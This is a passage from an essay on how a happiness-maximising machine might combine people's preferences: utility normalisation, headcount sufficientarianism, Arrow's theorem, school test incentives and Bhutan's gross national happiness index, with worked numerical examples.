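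People's preferences can differ in the same way. Suppose ten outcomes are possible. Fay gives five of them 0 and five of them 1. Gus gives one outcome 0, one outcome 1, four outcomes 0.45 and four 0.55. In a typical conflict, Fay has 1 at stake and Gus has 0.1, so range normalisation gives her ten times his weight. The standard deviation is 0.5 for Fay and about 0.23 for Gus. Dividing each person's values by their standard deviation changes the stakes to 2 and about 0.44, which gives Fay about four and a half times Gus's weight. She still wins most of their conflicts, but Gus can now outweigh her when a conflict involves one of his extreme outcomes.

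Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give two formal arguments for using the variance. In the first, a person's utilities are a point in space, with one axis for each option. Someone who gives every option the same number has no influence on the choice, and the points for such people form a straight line. The distance from a person's point to that line can therefore measure her influence. For a given number of options, the Euclidean distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving everyone equal distance means giving them equal variance.

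This argument depends on how we measure distance. If distance means the largest difference along any one axis, the same reasoning supports range normalisation. If it means the sum of the differences along all the axes, it supports equalising people's average distance from their median option. The paper acknowledges that ordinary distance is not obviously the right kind, though it has the mathematical attraction of treating all directions alike.

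The second argument comes from the theory of voting. Suppose we give Ann's preferences a tiny amount of extra weight, knowing nothing about anyone else's. The chance that this changes the choice between two options is proportional to the difference between her utilities for them. If it does, she gains that same difference. Her expected benefit is therefore proportional to the difference squared, and averaging the squared differences over all pairs of options gives twice the variance. Counting only the chance of changing the outcome would support equalising the average difference between pairs instead. The paper treats counting both as more natural, and tentatively concludes that variance normalisation is the best method of its kind.

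Some of the rival methods are less arbitrary than others. The economist Amartya Sen objected that setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 is no fairer than setting the worst at 0 and the *sum* of all the utilities at 1. Suppose Ann gives three options 0, 1 and 1, while Ben gives them 0, 0 and 1. Under Sen's alternative, Ann's best outcomes are worth 0.5 each and Ben's is worth 1, so a move from worst to best counts twice as much for him. Yet their scales are mirror images, since she has one bad option and he has one good one. The authors reasonably argue that mirror images should get equal weight, as they do under both range and variance normalisation.

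### Adding and removing options

The result of any such method depends on which options the designer includes. Suppose ten people are choosing between a park, a library and a pool, and have the following range-normalised utilities.

| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four people | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each of three people | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each of the other three | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

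The pool wins when all three options are available. If the library turns out to be impossible to build, everyone gives 1 to one of the remaining options and 0 to the other, and the park beats the pool by 6 to 4. Removing a losing option has changed the winner, and variance normalisation gives the same result. If the machine considers only two options at a time, its preferences form a cycle in which the library beats the park by 7 to 3, the pool beats the library by 7 to 3, and the park beats the pool by 6 to 4. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use an example of this form to prove that every method that normalises separately within each decision can produce cycles.

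They therefore prefer to fix each scale once, using the average variance across all possible decisions, weighted by how probable each decision was before any evidence. This also allows a decision to matter more to one party than to another. But it is much harder to use, because the designer must know roughly where each option lies among all possible options. It also requires a single set of probabilities for everyone, although people disagree about what is likely. The authors reply that any method of combining the preferences of people who disagree about probabilities already needs this.

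Probabilities also change the result in the odd-stars example. Suppose A and B each have a 50 per cent chance of an ice cream, whatever the number of stars. If we weight outcomes by probability and equalise variances, B's ice cream counts for about 9 times as much as A's when an odd number of stars has a 50 per cent chance, about twice as much at 1 per cent, and about 1.15 times as much at 0.1 per cent. Range normalisation over the same outcomes gives a ratio of 10 in every case. Equalising variances therefore partly answers Nisan's complaint about exotic outcomes, provided that they are improbable.

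### Caring about five lives

Even with a common unit, it is unclear which of a person's preferences should count. Richard Ngo raised this problem in *what we talk about when we talk about maximising utility*, a LessWrong post arguing that utilitarians should maximise well-being rather than the utility that represents people's choices. He supposed that he assigns utility U to his own happy life and U + 1 to his wife's, and that she does the converse. Their two happy lives then add up to 4U + 2, more than the 4U from four equally happy people who care only about themselves. Ngo called this double-counting.

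The commenter Said Achmiz objected that utilities in decision theory belong to whole states of the world, and a happy life is only part of one. Ngo answered that "I assign utility U to living a happy life" was shorthand for the difference between worlds in which he is happily alive and worlds in which he is not, all else being equal. Achmiz pointed out that this assumes the difference is the same whatever else is true. But a man might value his own survival at 10 if his wife lives and at 2 if she dies, and then no single U describes what his life is worth to him. Dolores had also used "shorthand" to defend a way of speaking, but only for what to call the machine's target, whereas Ngo's shorthand contains a substantive assumption about people's preferences.

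Ngo then restated the example in terms of whole worlds. Each member of a family of five gives every world a utility equal to the number of family members alive in it. If all five live, each has utility 5 and the family's total is 25. A loner gives 1 to worlds in which he survives and 0 to the rest. A machine that maximised the sum would let 24 loners die to save the family, even though each person values their own life equally. Achmiz asked what would happen if the loner wrote down 50, or 500, and said that the real problem was adding numbers that share no scale.

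Achmiz was right that the number 25 means nothing until someone fixes the units. But Ngo's restatement avoids the first objection, and his problem survives under some choices of units. He described two ways to measure how strongly people want something. Brain scans might show that everyone's emotions reach the same maximum at the thought of losing either their own life or their whole family. Twenty loners would then outweigh the family of five. Asking people which trades they would make might instead show that each family member cares at least five times as much about the family as about her own life, in which case the family would outweigh the loners.

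Range normalisation removes the excess by dividing each family member's utilities, which run from 0 to 5, by 5. Each member's maximum is then 1, so the family totals 5, the same as five loners. Saving one member is worth 0.2 to each of the five, or 1 in total, the same as saving a loner.

Normalisation can put people who care about others at a disadvantage in matters that concern only themselves. Suppose a family member and a loner would each accept up to a 1 per cent risk of death to have a room of their own, so both value the room at about 0.01 before normalisation. Afterwards, it is worth about 0.002 to the family member and still about 0.01 to the loner. Because she cares about four other people, her preference about her own room counts for only a fifth as much as before. The others may make up the difference if they care about her comfort as well as her survival, but the example does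 not guarantee that they do.

A commenter proposed giving everyone an equal amount of "voting power" to spread over outcomes. Ngo replied with the example of a teenager in love with someone who doesn't love her back. If she values both lives equally, she gives half her votes to each. Her own life then gets 0.5 and the other person's gets 1.5, and nothing makes up for the votes she gave away unless someone returns her affection. Ngo added that equal voting power makes saving a happy teenager with a bright future about as important as saving a nearly suicidal retiree who will die soon anyway, if staying alive is the strongest wish of both. The commenter thought other people's altruism would tip the balance towards the teenager. It might, but the result would then depend on their generosity, because the machine's scale can't account for the teenager having more to lose.

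### Preferences for other people's suffering

Preferences about other people can also be hostile. Suppose a man's only wish is that his neighbour should suffer. Range normalisation gives him 1 if the neighbour suffers and 0 otherwise. The neighbour wants many things, including a good marriage and a successful business, so avoiding the suffering takes up only 0.4 of his scale. Making the neighbour suffer therefore raises the total by 0.6. The man's wish gets more weight because it is his only one, just as the family member's wishes got less weight because she cared about so much.

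Limiting each person to one unit of utility does not stop small gains to many people from outweighing a serious harm to one. If avoiding the harm is worth the full unit to the victim, 51 people who each gain 0.02 from it outweigh him. Unnormalised sums have the same weakness, but a designer who adopted normalisation to prevent utility monsters might wrongly think it had solved this problem too.

An obvious fix is to ignore people's preferences about others. Ngo suggests something close to this, a measure of well-being that combines how a person feels with how far her desires about her own life are satisfied. It would leave out the hostile man's wish and count each family member's life only once. But parents may want a child, want it to have certain traits and a certain career, and want it to be happy. Ngo admits that he sees no clear point at which these wishes stop being about the parents'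 own lives. The designer would have to decide where that point lies as well as choose the scale.

### Defending a chosen scale

Someone could defend a normalisation as a discovery, claiming that everyone's best outcomes really are equally good for them. According to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Hausman argues that the scale from 0 to 1 is the only way to compare utilities that measure the strength of preferences. This has some plausibility if everyone's utilities have a top and a bottom, since two people who have everything they want seem equally satisfied, at least as far as their preferences go. The paper replies that its other methods show that this scale is not the only way. That refutes the uniqueness claim, but it does not show which method, if any, measures a real difference between people.

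A designer can also defend the scale as fair even if it is inaccurate. Perhaps some people do have much stronger preferences, and we give everyone the same range to stop those people from dominating. Or perhaps there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, and the scale is just a way of reaching an equitable agreement. Either defence is enough, but both concern how people ought to treat each other, so the designer cannot present the total as a neutral measurement.

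In their 2020 book *The Pursuit of Happiness*, the cognitive scientist Louis Narens and the philosopher Brian Skyrms develop the idea that people can agree on a common scale. *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?* (Browning and Veit, 2021) describes their view that people can deliberate until they settle on a convention for how many of one person's units equal one of another's. Measuring how many units of pleasure each person gets from a resource is then an empirical task, and the machine can add the results. Several conventions are possible and none is truer than another, so the comparisons have "a moral status rather than a factual one". People may always have relied on such conventions without noticing.

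The convention that emerges depends on how much goodwill people have and how far they try to exploit one another. A group with little power might accept a rate at which its pain counts for half as much as everyone else's, and on this view no fact about its pain would show the rate to be wrong. Browning and Veit find it hard to believe that there is no truth about how intense different people's experiences are. They suggest that humans' similar anatomy and shared evolutionary history might provide a natural basis for comparison, though they grant that scientists may never find one. But this would be a basis for comparing feelings, so it would be less help to a designer who wants to compare preferences such as A's wish about the stars.

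Narens and Skyrms also propose multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them, which avoids having to choose units. Suppose plan A gives Ann 8 and Ben 2, while plan B gives Ann 3 and Ben 6. The products are 16 and 18, so B wins. Doubling Ben's numbers doubles both products, so B still wins. If the utilities were added, the same doubling would change the winner from A to B. But multiplication needs a real zero, which they place at the line between pleasure and pain. They have no way to combine one group's pleasure with its pain, so they cannot use this method to judge a plan that produces both.

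A designer may not need exact units either. Ngo told Achmiz that social choice theorists, who study ways of combining individual preferences, mostly make only partial comparisons between people. In the earlier example, plan A gave Ann 3 units and plan B gave Ben 2. Plan A won unless one of Ben's units was worth more than 1.5 of Ann's. If we know only that his unit is worth between 0.8 and 1.3 of hers, plan A still wins. If the range is from 1 to 2, the machine can't choose between the plans until someone narrows it.

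## Counting the people above a fixed line

The machine in Dolores's reply only counts the people at or above a line. It is simpler than any design discussed so far because it doesn't average reports or add preferences.

For a fixed population, let L be the line and let N(a) be the number of people whose well-being in outcome a is L or higher. The headcount rule ranks a above b if N(a) is greater than N(b), and treats them as equally good if the counts are equal. Philosophers call the view behind this rule sufficientarianism, because it aims for as many people as possible to have enough.

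### One yes or no per person

Suppose the line is at 7 and five people are at 2, 5, 7, 8 and 10, so three count as happy. We can stretch or squeeze each person's scale differently, as long as we keep its order and leave 7 where it is. The five numbers might become −400, 6.99, 7, 7.01 and 1,000,000, and the count would still be three. Any such change keeps every other number on the same side of 7, so nobody crosses the line in any outcome.

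The headcount rule therefore needs no cardinal utility. Doubling Ben's numbers reversed the choice between plans A and B when the machine added utilities, but it doesn't change the headcount as long as his line doubles too. The machine needs only a yes or no for each person, not their full ranking of outcomes.

To count happy people, the machine must apply the same standard of happiness to everyone. Suppose Ann calls herself happy only when she is elated, while Ben calls himself happy whenever he is not in pain. If the machine accepts both standards, it can add Ben to the count by relieving his pain, and it will probably neglect Ann because elation is harder to produce. In *Sufficientarianism*, the main formal study of the headcount rule, Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022) acknowledge that it is hard to define a utility threshold that is comparable between people. They assume that everyone's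 well-being already lies on a common scale from 0 to 1.

The rule also gives every crossing of the line the same weight. If Ann rises above it and Ben falls below it, the count stays the same, even if Ann gained very little and Ben lost almost everything. Using the same line for everyone does not justify this equal weighting, so the designer has to defend it separately.

### Arrow's theorem and the zero-line

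The best-known result about combining preferences is the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no procedure for turning individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society can meet five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets them out. The procedure must handle every possible combination of individual rankings. It must always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle like the one with the park, the library and the pool. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, society must rank x above y (weak Pareto). Society's ranking of x and y must depend only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). There must also be no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become society's.

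Replacing the rankings with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities does not help. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains if each person has a cardinal utility function but nobody can compare one person's numbers with another's (Baccelli 2022, *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*). It disappears if we can compare either gains or levels between people.

In *A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route*, the philosopher Christian List (2001) kept utility ordinal but added a line at zero, so that we know each person's ranking of outcomes and which outcomes put her above zero. He found that this opens "new, albeit limited" ways around Arrow's theorem.

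The headcount rule uses exactly this information and meets all of Arrow's conditions except weak Pareto. Suppose the rule counts everyone at 7 or above. If everyone rises from 7 to 10, everyone is better off, but the count stays the same, so the rule ranks the two outcomes as equally good.

A crude fix is to let Ann's preferences break all ties. If everyone prefers x to y, then everyone who is above the line in y is above it in x too, so x has at least as high a count. If the counts are equal, Ann breaks the tie in favour of x, so the new rule satisfies weak Pareto. Ann isn't a dictator in Arrow's sense, because a higher count overrides her preference. With the line, a rule can therefore meet all the conditions together, though few people would want to use this one, because Ann would decide everything else once the machine had made everyone happy.

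No tie-breaker can avoid this while keeping Arrow's conditions. The line does not distinguish between outcomes in which everyone is above it, so the machine can order them only by people's rankings. If there are at least three such outcomes, Arrow's theorem applies to them, and one person's strict preferences must settle the order. The same is true of any group of outcomes in which the same people are happy, though a different person might have the final say in each group.

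List also studied what happens if strict preferences must still be transitive but ties need not be. The machine could then break ties only when everyone agrees. Suppose Ann and Ben are both above the line in three outcomes. Ann ranks them x, z, y, and Ben ranks them y, x, z. Both prefer x to z, so x beats z. They disagree about the other two pairs, so y ties with both x and z. This is not a proper ranking, because x is better than z, but the machine can still avoid z and choose either x or y. The method treats people alike and never passes over a unanimous improvement. Its weakness is that one dissenter is enough to produce a tie, even against eight billion people.

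A designer could instead give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count, a voting method that Baccelli discusses, gives an option one point each time a person ranks it above another option. Using it to break ties would treat everyone alike and respect unanimous preferences. But adding a third option that nobody chooses could reverse the order of the other two, just as removing the library changed the winner under normalisation.

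Baccelli argues that every way around Arrow's theorem relies on comparing something between people, even if it is not their welfare. The Borda count compares how many options each person ranks below a given one. List's result uses the sign of certain welfare differences, which for the headcount rule means whether a person is above or below the line.

A designer can use a fixed line without counting the people above it. In *Social Choice with a Poverty Line* (2015), the economist Eric Maskin also puts a line at zero, and welfare below it subtracts from social welfare. He assumes that we may multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number but may not shift them up or down. He also requires that small changes in well-being never cause jumps in the social ranking, and that it never becomes easier for one person's gains to make up for another's losses as those losses grow. Together with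 Arrow-like conditions and equal treatment, these requirements leave only rules that add up utilities after multiplying those below zero by some weight of at least one. With a weight of 2, people at 5, 3 and −1 have a total of 5 + 3 − 2 = 6.

The headcount rule fails Maskin's condition about jumps. If the line is at 7, moving someone from 6.999 to 7 raises the score by one, as much as moving someone from 0 to 10. A designer who wants a headcount therefore needs a reason to ignore how far people are from the line.

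### Frankfurt's argument for enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered such a reason in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987). Suppose ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are only forty units. If everyone got an equal share of four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Frankfurt concluded that what matters is whether people have enough. If everyone had enough, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some had more than others" (quoted by Alcantud and colleagues).

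The example works because four units are no better than none, so nobody loses anything by receiving none. Happiness isn't usually like that, since someone at 6 on a ten-point scale is much better off than someone at 0, even if neither counts as happy. Frankfurt was also writing mainly about money, and it is easier to believe that a millionaire has enough money than that a mildly contented person has enough happiness. His argument therefore supports the headcount rule much more strongly if the line marks something like survival than if it is just a point on a smooth scale.

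### What the axioms commit a designer to

Alcantud and colleagues proved that the headcount rule is the only ranking of outcomes that satisfies four conditions. They do not claim that the conditions are correct. They meant the result to show what the rule involves, so that anyone who finds a condition unacceptable knows to reject the rule too.

Monotonicity requires that an outcome never becomes worse when some people gain and nobody loses. This is a very weak requirement, because the outcome need not become better. Separability requires the machine to ignore the well-being of anyone a choice does not affect. If a choice affects only Ann and Ben, the machine must reach the same answer whether everyone else is blissful or miserable. This makes choices easier to compute, but it means the designer must ignore how Ann's position compares with her neighbours'.

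The prioritarian threshold condition requires that there be some level at which an outcome where everyone has exactly that level is better than any outcome where one person is below it and everyone else shares some other level. If everyone is at that level, the machine may not push Ann below it, however happy that would make everyone else. This protection depends on everyone else already being at that level. If Ben and Carol are just below it, the headcount rule requires the machine to sacrifice Ann to lift them both to it.

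The most unusual condition is absolute individual improvement. Suppose the machine prefers outcome a to outcome b. If we raise Ann to the highest possible level in a, change her level in b in any way, and leave everyone else's levels alone, the machine must not switch to preferring b. Adding utilities violates this condition. Suppose Ann is at 0.9 and Ben at 0.3 in a, while both are at 0.4 in b, so the totals are 1.2 and 0.8. If we raise Ann to 1 in a and to 0.95 in b, the totals become 1.3 and 1.35, and b wins. With a line at 0.5, the headcount rule first ranks a above b, by one happy person to none, and then ranks them equally. It never switches to b, even though Ben is better off in b and Ann is now only slightly worse off there.

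A designer who accepts the last two conditions because they seem to protect individuals must also accept that gains above the line have no value. Suppose there are two people, Ann and Ben, and the line is at 0.7. The prioritarian threshold implies that having both at 0.7 is better than having Ann at 1 and Ben at 0.5. If we now raise Ben to 1 in both outcomes, absolute individual improvement implies that having Ann at 0.7 and Ben at 1 is at least as good as having both at 1. By monotonicity it can't be better, so the two outcomes are equally good, and raising Ann from 0.7 to 1 adds no value.

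Absolute individual improvement also rules out a second line. A designer might want one line for escaping misery and another for flourishing, each with its own guarantee. Suppose the lines are at 0.3 and 0.7. By the lower line's guarantee, both people at 0.3 is better than Ann at 0.7 and Ben at 0. Raising Ben to 1 in the first outcome and to 0.7 in the second must not reverse the order, so Ann at 0.3 and Ben at 1 would be at least as good as both at 0.7. But the upper line's guarantee requires it to be worse. The conditions don't determine where the single remaining line should be.

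The four conditions do imply that swapping two people's positions makes no difference, so the designer gets equal treatment without assuming it.

Alcantud and colleagues also derive the rule from a noninterference principle, inspired by John Stuart Mill's view that society should interfere with people only to prevent harm to others. The principle covers changes that affect only one person. Suppose the machine prefers a to b, and Dan then loses some well-being in both outcomes through his own carelessness. If Dan is still better off in a than in b, the machine must not switch to b. Noninterference can replace both monotonicity and absolute individual improvement in the proof. Critics object that it ignores the size of the change, which might matter a great deal if Dan has become the worst-off person.

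Noninterference also makes it harder to break ties. No complete and transitive ranking of these outcomes satisfies both noninterference and weak Pareto unless it always follows one person's preferences. If the designer adds a tie-breaker that respects unanimous gains, the machine must therefore either violate noninterference or always follow one person's preferences.

The third route to the rule uses a modified form of neutrality, the principle that only the direction of each person's gain or loss matters. Full neutrality is hard to accept. The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out that if it is better to take one chocolate from someone who has them all and give it to someone who has none, neutrality implies that it is also better to hand over the whole box. The headcount rule avoids this because its ranking also depends on whether a gain or loss takes someone across the line.

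### Enough food and water

All these results assume that the designer can measure well-being. In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Chambers and Ye (2023) avoid this assumption by looking at what people consume. Their rule specifies a set of sufficient bundles of goods, such as enough food together with enough clean water, and ranks outcomes by how many people have a bundle in that set.

Chambers and Ye derive the rule from a principle they call sufficientarian judgment. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical bundles, and a change in Alice's bundle makes society worse off. Since they started out equal, Alice must now be worse off than Bob. The principle says that no change in Bob's bundle can then improve society, so society can improve only by helping Alice. Chambers and Ye also require that swapping people makes no difference, that unaffected people don't influence the machine's ranking, and that the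 ranking is complete and transitive. The headcount rule is the only kind of ranking that meets all these conditions.

The proof shows why such strong concern for the worst-off person leads to a rule with only two categories. Suppose society could distinguish three kinds of bundle, good, middling and bad. Everyone starts with a middling bundle, and Alice's becomes bad. Under sufficientarian judgment, upgrading Bob from middling to good would not help. But if the machine ignores unaffected people, upgrading him must be an improvement whatever Alice has. These requirements contradict each other, so there can be at most two kinds of bundle, sufficient and insufficient.

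In a stricter version, the designer sets a minimum amount of each good, and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. For example, a person with too little food doesn't have enough, no matter how much water she gets.

This design needs no measure of happiness, and an inspector could check it by looking at what goods people have. But it assumes that everyone with the same bundle is equally well off, which Chambers and Ye acknowledge is an implicit interpersonal comparison. If Ann needs insulin and Ben doesn't, a bundle without insulin can be enough for him but fatal for her. The designer could add health to the bundle's description, but would then have to decide how much health and how much insulin count as enough.

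### Taking from the worst off

The headcount rule can favour plans that help people near the line at the expense of people far below it. Suppose the line is at 7 and a machine can leave five people as they are or adopt one of three plans.

| | Ann | Ben | Carol | Dan | Fay | Happy people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 34 |
| Plan A | 0 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 32 |
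| Plan B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 37 |
| Plan C | 4 | 6.5 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 38.5 |

The machine chooses plan A, which takes everything from Ann to raise Ben by one point. It ranks plan B, which doubles Ann's well-being without lowering anyone else's, equal to doing nothing. Plan C makes all five people better off, but it also ties with doing nothing.

Sen criticised official poverty statistics on similar grounds in 1976. Many governments measure poverty by counting the people with incomes below a poverty line. Sen argued that a measure of poverty should rise when a poor person becomes poorer, and also when money moves from a poor person to someone richer. The count can fail to rise in both cases. A government can even reduce measured poverty by taking money from the poorest people and giving it to those just below the line. Sen proposed an index that also accounts for how far the poor are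 below the line and how unequal their incomes are.

Defenders of counting can reply that a second criterion could rank outcomes with equal counts. For example, the machine might prefer the outcome where people fall short of the line by the smallest total amount. That total is 5 with no change, 2 under plan B and 3.5 under plan C, so the machine would rank B first, C second and no change last.

This reply accounts for Ann's gain in plan B, which the count missed, but the machine still chooses plan A despite its total shortfall of 7. The shortfall criterion applies only when counts are equal, and plan A has a higher count. The criterion can't distinguish between everyone being at 7 and everyone being at 10. Adding Ann's shortfall to Ben's also requires cardinal utility in a shared unit, which the machine was supposed to do without. Comparing the worst-off person in each outcome would require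 only levels, and would still put B first among the tied options.

To stop plan A, the designer has to let a large enough shortfall outweigh a higher count. One way is to give partial credit to people below the line, as Bhutan's official happiness index does. The machine then no longer simply maximises the number of happy people.

### Schools that count passes

American schools have worked under a similar rule. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, judged schools largely by how many of their pupils passed state tests. Suppose a teacher has ten spare hours and three pupils. One pupil is 2 marks short of a pass, another is 40 marks short, and the third is already certain to pass. If an hour of tuition raises a pupil's score by one mark, the teacher can increase the number of passes only by spending two hours on the first pupil. The other eight hours won't change that number,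 whoever gets them.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied whether such incentives changed which pupils learned more in Chicago's public schools. They examined No Child Left Behind, introduced in 2002, and similar reforms the school district introduced in 1996. Their difference-in-differences design compared how much outcomes changed across groups or periods, to separate the effects of the reforms from differences that already existed. After each round of reform, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the achievement range, but not among the most academically disadvantaged pupils.

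The passing standard also varied between grades and years. This variation helped to test whether teachers had simply found average pupils easier to teach. The results suggest that when the standard changed, teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near the new one.

To explain the pattern, Neal and Schanzenbach also cite the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings's research on how Texas teachers changed their behaviour, as well as press reports. In one report, a teacher described being told to "cross off the kids who would never pass" and those who would pass if they took the test the next day, and then to concentrate on the rest.

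Research on other school systems is mixed on who gains and who loses, partly because researchers studied different outcomes in different settings. The height of the standard may also matter. If most pupils already pass, those near the line are among the weakest in the school, so counting passes gives teachers a reason to help them. If the standard is demanding, the weakest pupils are far below it and teachers have less reason to help them. The Chicago results therefore do not show that counting always harms the people at the bottom.

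Schools are also a limited guide to a machine that counts happy people. Teachers care about pupils who cannot affect the count, and they have other duties. A machine whose only objective was the headcount would have no such reasons to help anyone far from the line. It might also take well-being from people comfortably above the line, whereas teachers can hardly take knowledge from one pupil to give to another. If Fay is at 9, the machine can use two points of her well-being to help Ben and still count her as happy. But a machine with enough resources to lift everyone over the line would have no reason to neglect anyone below it. The problem arises only when it can't help them all, or when doing so would use too many resources.

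Errors in measuring people's well-being also do more harm when the machine concentrates on those near the line. If it measures Ben's level as 7 when it is really 6.9, it will stop helping him just before he becomes happy. A machine that is uncertain where people are, or where the line is, has to choose between gambles, which raises further problems.

### The same rule on a ballot

Approval voting applies the headcount rule to elections. Each voter marks every candidate she finds acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins. If the candidates are possible futures and a mark means "I would be happy with this", the winner is the future that makes the most people happy.

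Each voter draws her own line, however, so two people's marks need not mean the same level of satisfaction. A voter may also want to move her line depending on which options are likely to win. Suppose Carol values the pool at 9, the library at 6 and the park at 2. If the pool and the park tie and an even lottery decides between them, the lottery is worth 5.5 to her, so she would like the library to join the tie. But if the pool and the library tie, the lottery is worth 7.5, and she would rather remove the library. *Pareto Efficient Nash Implementation Via Approval Voting* (2015) builds its main proof on this pattern, in which a voter wants to add options better than the lottery and remove those that are worse. The result does not require cardinal utilities, provided that voters prefer lotteries that shift probability towards things they like better.

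Carol's opinion of the library is the same in both cases, but she has a reason to approve of it in only one. If Dolores's machine asked people which futures would make them happy, and they knew it would count their answers, they would have the same reason to move their lines.

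## Bhutan's official count of happy citizens

Bhutan counts its happy citizens and gives partial credit for people below the happiness threshold. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck declared in the 1970s that gross national happiness (GNH) mattered more than gross domestic product, and the 2008 constitution directs the state to promote the conditions for pursuing it. To measure progress, the Centre for Bhutan Studies, a research institute in the capital, built the GNH index with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a research group at the University of Oxford.

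The index counts people as happy if they have enough of the things its designers think a happy life requires. The survey included questions such as "How happy am I?", but according to a chapter in the World Happiness Report, the index leaves them out.

### Nine domains and two kinds of cutoff

The index measures nine areas of life, called domains, with 33 indicators built from 124 survey variables. Each indicator has a sufficiency cutoff, the level that counts as enough. According to an article by Karma Ura, who led the work on the index, the cutoff is 1.5 times the poverty line for income and eight hours for sleep. Alkire (2022) gives a cutoff of six years for education. Exceeding a cutoff adds nothing to the score, so someone with sixteen years of schooling scores the same as someone with six.

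The designers took some cutoffs from national or international standards. For others, such as the one for positive emotions, they found no standard and made value judgements, which they discussed with officials and local communities.

Each domain has a ninth of the total weight. *An Extensive Analysis of GNH Index* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2012) shows how the 2010 index divides that weight among the indicators.

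| Domain | Indicators, with their percentage of the domain's weight |
|---|---|
| Psychological wellbeing | Life satisfaction 33, spirituality 33, positive emotions 17, negative emotions 17 |
| Health | Healthy days 30, disability 30, mental health 30, self-reported health 10 |
| Time use | Work 50, sleep 50 |
| Education | Literacy 30, schooling 30, knowledge 20, values 20 |
| Culture | Artisan skills 30, cultural participation 30, native language 20, Driglam Namzha (a traditional code of conduct) 20 |
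| Good governance | Political participation 40, services 40, government performance 10, fundamental rights 10 |
| Community vitality | Donations of time and money 30, safety 30, community relationships 20, family 20 |
| Ecology | Wildlife damage 40, urban issues 40, responsibility towards the environment 10, ecological issues 10 |
| Living standards | Income 33, assets 33, housing 33 |

A person's score is the total weight of the indicators in which she has enough. The index counts her as happy if she scores at least 66 per cent, roughly equivalent to six complete domains, whichever indicators make up the total.

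People with very different lives can therefore count as happy. Karma Lhadon, a 70-year-old widow and farmer, qualified in the 2022 survey with a score of 71 per cent. She is poor and cannot read, and monkeys and boar often destroy her crops, but she is healthy, deeply religious and part of a lively community. The index would even count someone as happy who was ill, poor and dissatisfied with her life, because a person who lacked everything under psychological wellbeing, health and living standards but had enough of everything else would score 66.7 per cent.

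### Partial credit below the line

The calculation adapts the Alkire–Foster method, which the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed to measure poverty. That method multiplies the share of people who are poor by the average share of things that poor people lack. Bhutan's index replaces "poor" with "not yet happy" and subtracts the result from 1, which is the same as calculating

GNH = share happy + (share not yet happy × their average sufficiency).

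Suppose four people out of ten are happy and the other six have an average score of 50 per cent. The index is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70. If one of the six then rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the average for the six becomes 55 per cent and the index rises to 0.73, while a plain headcount of happy people stays at four out of ten.

The line still matters a lot, because the formula treats every happy person as though she had enough of everything. Raising Ben from 60 to 66 per cent moves his contribution from 0.60 to 1, which adds 0.04 to the index for the group of ten. Raising Ann from 30 to 60 per cent adds only 0.03, although she gains five times as many percentage points. Improvements for someone already above the line add nothing.

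Ura, Alkire and colleagues (2012), in *A Short Guide to Gross National Happiness Index*, claim that the formula creates a "greater incentive" to reduce what not-yet-happy people lack. This is true compared with a plain headcount, but the index still rises most when people just below the line are lifted over it. A machine that maximised the index could reduce Ann from 30 per cent to zero to bring Ben from 60 to 66, because Ann's loss would lower the index by 0.03 and Ben's gain would raise it by 0.04. Partial credit protects people only if they start with enough that their loss would outweigh the gain to others. If Ann started at 45 per cent, her loss would lower the index by 0.045, and the machine would leave her alone.

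### What the surveys found

The 2010 survey interviewed 7,142 people aged 15 or over, and the 2022 survey interviewed 11,052. The index was 0.743 in 2010, 0.756 in 2015 and 0.781 in 2022. Ura and colleagues' 2012 analysis and OPHI's *Gross National Happiness* give the share of people in each category for 2010 and 2022.

| | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Deeply happy (score of 77% or more) | 8.3% | 9.5% |
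| Extensively happy (66% to just under 77%) | 32.6% | 38.6% |
| Narrowly happy (50% to just under 66%) | 48.7% | 45.5% |
| Unhappy (below 50%) | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| Counted as happy (top two groups) | 40.9% | 48.1% |
| Average score of the not yet happy | 56.6% | 57.9% |

The average score of people below the line barely changed. If it had stayed at 56.6 per cent while the share of happy people rose to 48.1 per cent, the index would still have reached about 0.775. Roughly four-fifths of the increase since 2010 therefore came from the larger share of people above the line.

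According to the Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023), the main improvements after 2015 were in housing, income, schooling, services and literacy. Positive emotions also increased despite the pandemic. Mental health, healthy days, and cultural and political participation declined.

In 2010, the index counted 49 per cent of men as happy and 33 per cent of women. The figures were 50 per cent in towns and 37 per cent in the countryside. Among people who had never married, 50 per cent were happy, compared with 19 per cent of the widowed. About 18 per cent of people over 60 were in the unhappy group, compared with 5 per cent of those under 20. Part of the age difference arises because the index measures schooling and health, and older Bhutanese have had less schooling and tend to be in worse health.

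Women's index was still lower than men's in 2022, although it had risen faster. Income made less difference than one might expect. The index counted 29 per cent of the poorest fifth of the population as happy, and 41 per cent of the richest fifth as not yet happy.

### Moving the line

Asia News Network (2023) wrote in May that 93.6 per cent of Bhutanese "report feeling happy". This figure comes from the same survey as the official 48.1 per cent. The higher figure includes the narrowly happy, whom the index classes as not yet happy, and it is based on people's scores, not on how they said they felt.

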